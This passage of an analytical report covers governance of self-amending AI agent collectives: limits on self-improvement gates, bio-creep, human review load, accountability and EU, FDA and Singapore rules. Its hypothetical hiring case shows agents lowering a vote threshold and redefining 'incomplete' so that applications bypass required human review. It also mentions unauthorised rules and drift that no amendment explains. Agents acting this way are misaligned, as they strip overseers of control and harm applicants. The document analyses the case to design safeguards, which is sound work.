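*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either decision is wrong. A gate can still be safe if it rejects every doubtful change, but it will then miss some improvements.

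Moser and colleagues show that tests of limited length can give guarantees about the measured score but not about true performance. A series of changes can raise the measured score every time while lowering true performance. For example, a test that ran every fishing law for exactly 12 rounds would favour laws that let agents take the last fish in round 12.

### Limits on size and rate

Smaller steps are easier to review and reverse. *SkillOpt* (2026) caps the number of edits to an agent's written skills at each step, because unlimited rewrites can erase useful rules or introduce incompatible ones. By default, the cap starts high and shrinks. But the number of edits is a poor measure of their effect. In the worked example, a one-character edit lowered the amendment threshold from 4 to 3, and D and E lost their votes as a result.

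Limits on lost performance avoid this problem, but someone must choose which version to compare each update with. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied updates to diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Suppose an update may lose one point on either detecting disease or clearing healthy patients if it improves slightly on the other. One update loses a point on detecting disease and gains a tenth of a point on clearing healthy patients, and the next does the opposite. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 0.9 points.

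Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and it occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval policies. Artikis's distance limit and AGORA's gate also allow it. Comparing each revision only with the original version does not prevent the decline, because a system that has improved by ten points can lose them all and still pass. Feng and colleagues' better policies, which checked updates against previously approved versions and controlled errors across the whole sequence, greatly reduced the decline while still approving most of the beneficial updates. An agent collective could do something similar by comparing each revision with both the current version and the best one so far.

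Rate limits give reviewers time, as the delays on Tezos do, but they slow only changes made through the official procedure. A collective limited to one amendment a month can still write to its members' memories every hour. Tallam therefore recommends that reviewers work at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing.

### Human approval

People can reject a change for a reason that nobody wrote down in advance. A program can check whether a withdrawal exceeds a limit, but it is much harder to program a check for whether a proposal suits the group's purpose. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say that real financial systems would need human approval for significant changes, but their experiment included no people, so it does not show how well human reviewers would do.

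*Living constitutions* (2026) simulates a committee that continually amends a constitution for AI models. The simulation varies the share of bad actors in the population and the share of committee seats held by developers, who are assumed to mean well. Its results depend heavily on assumed probabilities, so they are weak evidence about real committees.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 2,306 rules in Tayebati and colleagues' experiment would have needed 192 hours. Reviewing only the rules that passed the gate would still have taken 104 hours.

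Requiring approval only for changes that could weaken the other limits can save effort. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) argues that any change to an evaluator or an update procedure needs approval from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) likewise keeps all its safeguards in parts of the system that the agent cannot edit, and recommends that people review the evolved code before using it. In a collective, changes to membership, voting rights and permissions should also need approval.

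Reviewers also need to look beyond proposals, because members can develop habits that no one submits for approval. Tallam suggests recording how a system behaves at the start and comparing its later behaviour with that record. Reviewers of a collective could give the whole group the same test situations every month, including some that reward members for breaking a rule, and look for changes in behaviour that no amendment explains.

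## Who is answerable after the rules have changed

When tests reveal harmful behaviour in a collective, somebody has to explain it, stop it and compensate whoever it hurt. In the minimal model, a person or a regulator approved the original rules (*r*₀, *a*₀), but after *n* amendments the collective runs on (*r*ₙ, *a*ₙ), which cause harm. Each amendment may have followed the amendment rule in force at the time, even though nobody outside the collective approved the final rules as a whole.

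### One applicant and four versions

Suppose a retailer buys five agents from a vendor to screen job applications. The agents run on a third company's model. They can amend their rules by vote alone, except that a manager must also sign any change to the number of votes an amendment needs.

| Version | Change | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recruiter reads every rejected application; amendments take four votes | The retailer's personnel director |
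| 2 | Amendments take three votes | Four agents and a manager |
| 3 | Agents "close" incomplete applications instead of rejecting them | Three agents |
| 4 | "Incomplete" includes any unexplained career gap of over a year | Three agents |

Then someone who spent two years caring for a parent applies for a job. The rule that a recruiter reads every rejection is still in force and its wording has not changed, but the agents close the application without a person seeing it.

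The vendor designed the amendment rule, which protected the voting threshold but let the agents change the definitions. That mistake was foreseeable, although the vendor could not have known which definition the agents would change. The retailer chose to let agents rewrite rules about applicants and saved money by doing so. It could have read the amendments or stopped the agents on any day.

The manager's responsibility is harder to judge. Versions 3 and 4 passed with three votes each, which was enough only because the manager had signed version 2. But the manager approved a change to the number of votes required, and the harm came two versions later. How much the manager should have foreseen depends on whether the request described a way to speed up routine changes or listed what three agents could do with their new power.

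The model's maker influenced how the agents vote. If it knew that the model approves almost any reasonable-sounding amendment and kept quiet, it shares the responsibility. Otherwise it had little to do with the outcome, since it never saw the rules and could not have stopped the changes. The agents voted for the changes, but they have no money to compensate the applicant, and deleting the agents would not get the application read.

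### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Applied to the retailer, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The director could not foresee version 4, and the manager controlled only one step towards it.
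3. Agents cannot bear responsibility themselves.
4. So the applicant suffered a wrong for which nobody is responsible.

The usual reply is that whoever authorises a procedure answers for its results. Let *R* be the set of all rules that permitted amendments can reach from (*r*₀, *a*₀). The director who approved the starting rules in effect accepted everything in *R*, as someone who signs a blank cheque accepts whatever amount the holder writes in. The director needed only to see that agents who can redefine words can cut out the recruiter, not to predict version 4. An invariant could have removed rules that allow this from *R*.

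This reply works well for the duty to explain and compensate. Employers in many countries already pay for harm their staff do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The reply works less well for blame, because *R* may be far too large for anyone to survey. The first premise of the gap argument is plausible for blame but much less so for compensation, so both sides can be partly right. The applicant probably cares less about this dispute than about somebody having a duty to reopen the file.

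The reply also barely covers changes that no procedure produced. Agents' habits can drift without an amendment, and the agents on OpenAI's message board made rules that nobody had authorised. Responsibility for such changes has to depend on the decision to run the agents at all and on how well somebody watched them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes a position close to the reply. It holds that the organisations deploying agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do. It acknowledges that involving many companies and teams diffuses accountability, and advises deployers to settle each party's obligations beforehand. In one of its examples, a report-drafting system at PwC Singapore, the owner of the use case answers for responsible use, a risk team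 advises on controls, the developers manage changes to the system, and specialists approve the drafts. The retailer would also need to name the person who answers for the amendment rule.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Their provider, usually the company that develops them, must show in a "conformity assessment" that they meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. A system changed in this way counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A third party that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

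These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, who warned before the change became law that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Self-amendment could make this worse. Even if the agents replaced every rule they started with, the retailer could argue that the design had not changed, because it had always let agents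 change the rules.

If the Act does apply, Version 3 is probably a substantial modification unless the vendor's assessment had covered it, because it takes applications away from the recruiter and so affects human oversight. Version 2 is harder to classify, because lowering the threshold changed nothing for applicants on the day it took effect. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, whereas the Act's explanatory *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, includes any change that "may affect" it. Version 2 fits the recital's wording better, but recitals guide the interpretation of EU law and are not themselves binding.

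It is also unclear who would become the provider, since agents made the change and an agent cannot take on legal duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, identifies a related problem. A company becomes a provider if it turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, but this rule is poorly suited to cases where the purpose emerges from an agent's own behaviour rather than a company's deliberate choice. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

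Another of CERRE's examples suggests that regulators should assess a collective as a whole. A hospital uses four AI systems in sequence, and the first scores each patient's risk before surgery. The vendor updates this first system under a plan that the original assessment covered. The scores shift, so two later systems, one that advises on anaesthetics and one that watches for deterioration, may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. The risk to patients can rise even though nobody has substantially modified any single system.

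### Changes approved in advance

When a system keeps learning after sale, changes to how it works are not substantial modifications under the AI Act if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them with the original system. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of that risk assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without applying again each time. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk,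 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A manufacturer might plan to retrain a scan-reading program every three months and release the new version only if it passes a fixed test. The test should not only compare each version with the previous one, because that could allow the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues studied.

Either approach could suit a collective that picks its rules from a short list. For example, an assessor could examine every valid rule set in Artikis's protocol before deployment. A collective that writes rules in plain language has no such list. Just 20 independent yes-or-no clauses produce 1,048,576 rule sets, and the agents could always add another clause. An assessor would instead have to approve limits on the rules and check that software enforces those limits.

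Neither approach fits self-amendment well. A change control plan is trustworthy because the method for testing changes stays the same while the device changes. In the minimal model, the regulator accepts future versions of *r* because it has examined *a*. Once the agents rewrite *a*, the regulator no longer has that reason to accept the next change. A change to *a* should therefore need fresh approval from outside, even when it has no immediate effect. So should changes to the definitions and membership rules that decide what the protected rules cover, because otherwise version 4 would not need approval.

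### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026 and updated that May and June, goes into more detail about agents than these laws do. Following it is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Its main recommendations for tracing responsibility are:

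- **Identity.** Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The organisation should also record whether the agent acted independently or on somebody's behalf.
- **Authority.** People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.
- **Approval.** A person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, and the riskiest may call for a written justification from the approver.
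- **Logs.** Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure.

In a collective, an agent's identity has to be traceable to a person or a department. Tying it only to a supervising agent is not enough, because that agent may itself answer to another agent.

The advice on reviewing changes also needs adapting. IMDA suggests light review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and full review for a new model or a change in the agents' autonomy. But a collective's constitution is often part of its prompt, so replacing "four votes" with "three votes" could count as a prompt refinement even though it shifts power among the agents. Reviewers should sort amendments by what the rule controls rather than by where it appears.

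US guidance is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project to study how agents can keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intentions, and how to link each action to a human authorisation. It imposes no requirements. The project would begin with agents inside businesses and leave aside external agents from untrusted sources. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

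### What an amendment record must contain

A log of actions would show only that the agents closed the application. An investigator also needs a separate record of every rule amendment to find out why the agents were able to close it and who let them.

| Entry | What it would settle at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Complete old and new text, including definitions, prompts and code | How "closed" applications escaped the rule on rejections |
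| The proposer, and the person or department responsible for it | Whom to question first |
| Every vote, who was entitled to vote, and the rule used to count | That versions 3 and 4 would have failed under the original threshold |
| Exactly what the voters and any human approver saw | Whether the manager had any warning |
| The tests, their results, and the version of the tests | Whether anyone tried an application with a career gap |
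| When the change took effect, and the version behind each later action | Whether the agents acted under version 3 or version 4 |

The last entry connects the rest because, if every action carries a version number and every version points to the one before it and to its own amendment record, an investigator can start from the closed application and reach the director's original approval in three steps. The machine that acted should supply the number, because two machines may apply different versions at the same moment. METR had no such index when it investigated the message board.

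The record should cover what the agents saw when they voted as carefully as how they voted, since Rehm's agents voted differently on the same law when the ballot named a victim. The agents' stated reasons are less useful, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The same problem affects NIST's idea of logging intentions. The record should also include failed proposals, because version 3 would look different if the agents had already voted it down five times.

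When a rule exists only as text, the version number shows which text an agent received, but not whether the agent obeyed it. A reviewer can still use the record to detect drift by measuring the share of actions each month that contradict the version they ran under. If that share rises, agents are breaking the written rules more often.

### When approvals outpace review

Suppose the retailer responds to the complaint by requiring the manager's signature on every amendment. The manager has an hour a day for this and needs ten minutes to think through each amendment, which is enough time for six a day. If the agents pass 30 a day, either the queue grows by 24 a day or each amendment gets two minutes. With only two minutes each, the manager's signatures would suggest careful review that didn't happen.

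IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify agents' proposals, and how fast they respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who receives good proposals will also reject few of them. The retailer could get clearer evidence by occasionally inserting a harmful amendment, which software would block whatever the manager decided, and counting how many the manager catches.

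IMDA advises denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. Treating unreviewed amendments the same way would keep the last approved rules in force, which is usually safer. If those rules are causing harm, the retailer can pause the agents until someone has reviewed the proposed fix.

Approvals could also expire. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. A personnel director renews the agent's authority before each monthly run. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out, and hardware blocks anything beyond that. A collective's amendments could lapse after a month unless a person renewed them. At six reviews a day and 20 working days a month, the retailer's manager could keep at most 120 amendments in force, and fewer if the manager also had to review new ones. Some useful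 rules would lapse, and each lapse would have the same limits as any other rollback.

The retailer decides how many amendments its agents may pass in a day and how many hours its staff have to read them. If it allows 30 amendments and pays for one hour of reading, it has chosen to give the manager an average of two minutes for each, and it should answer for what the manager misses.
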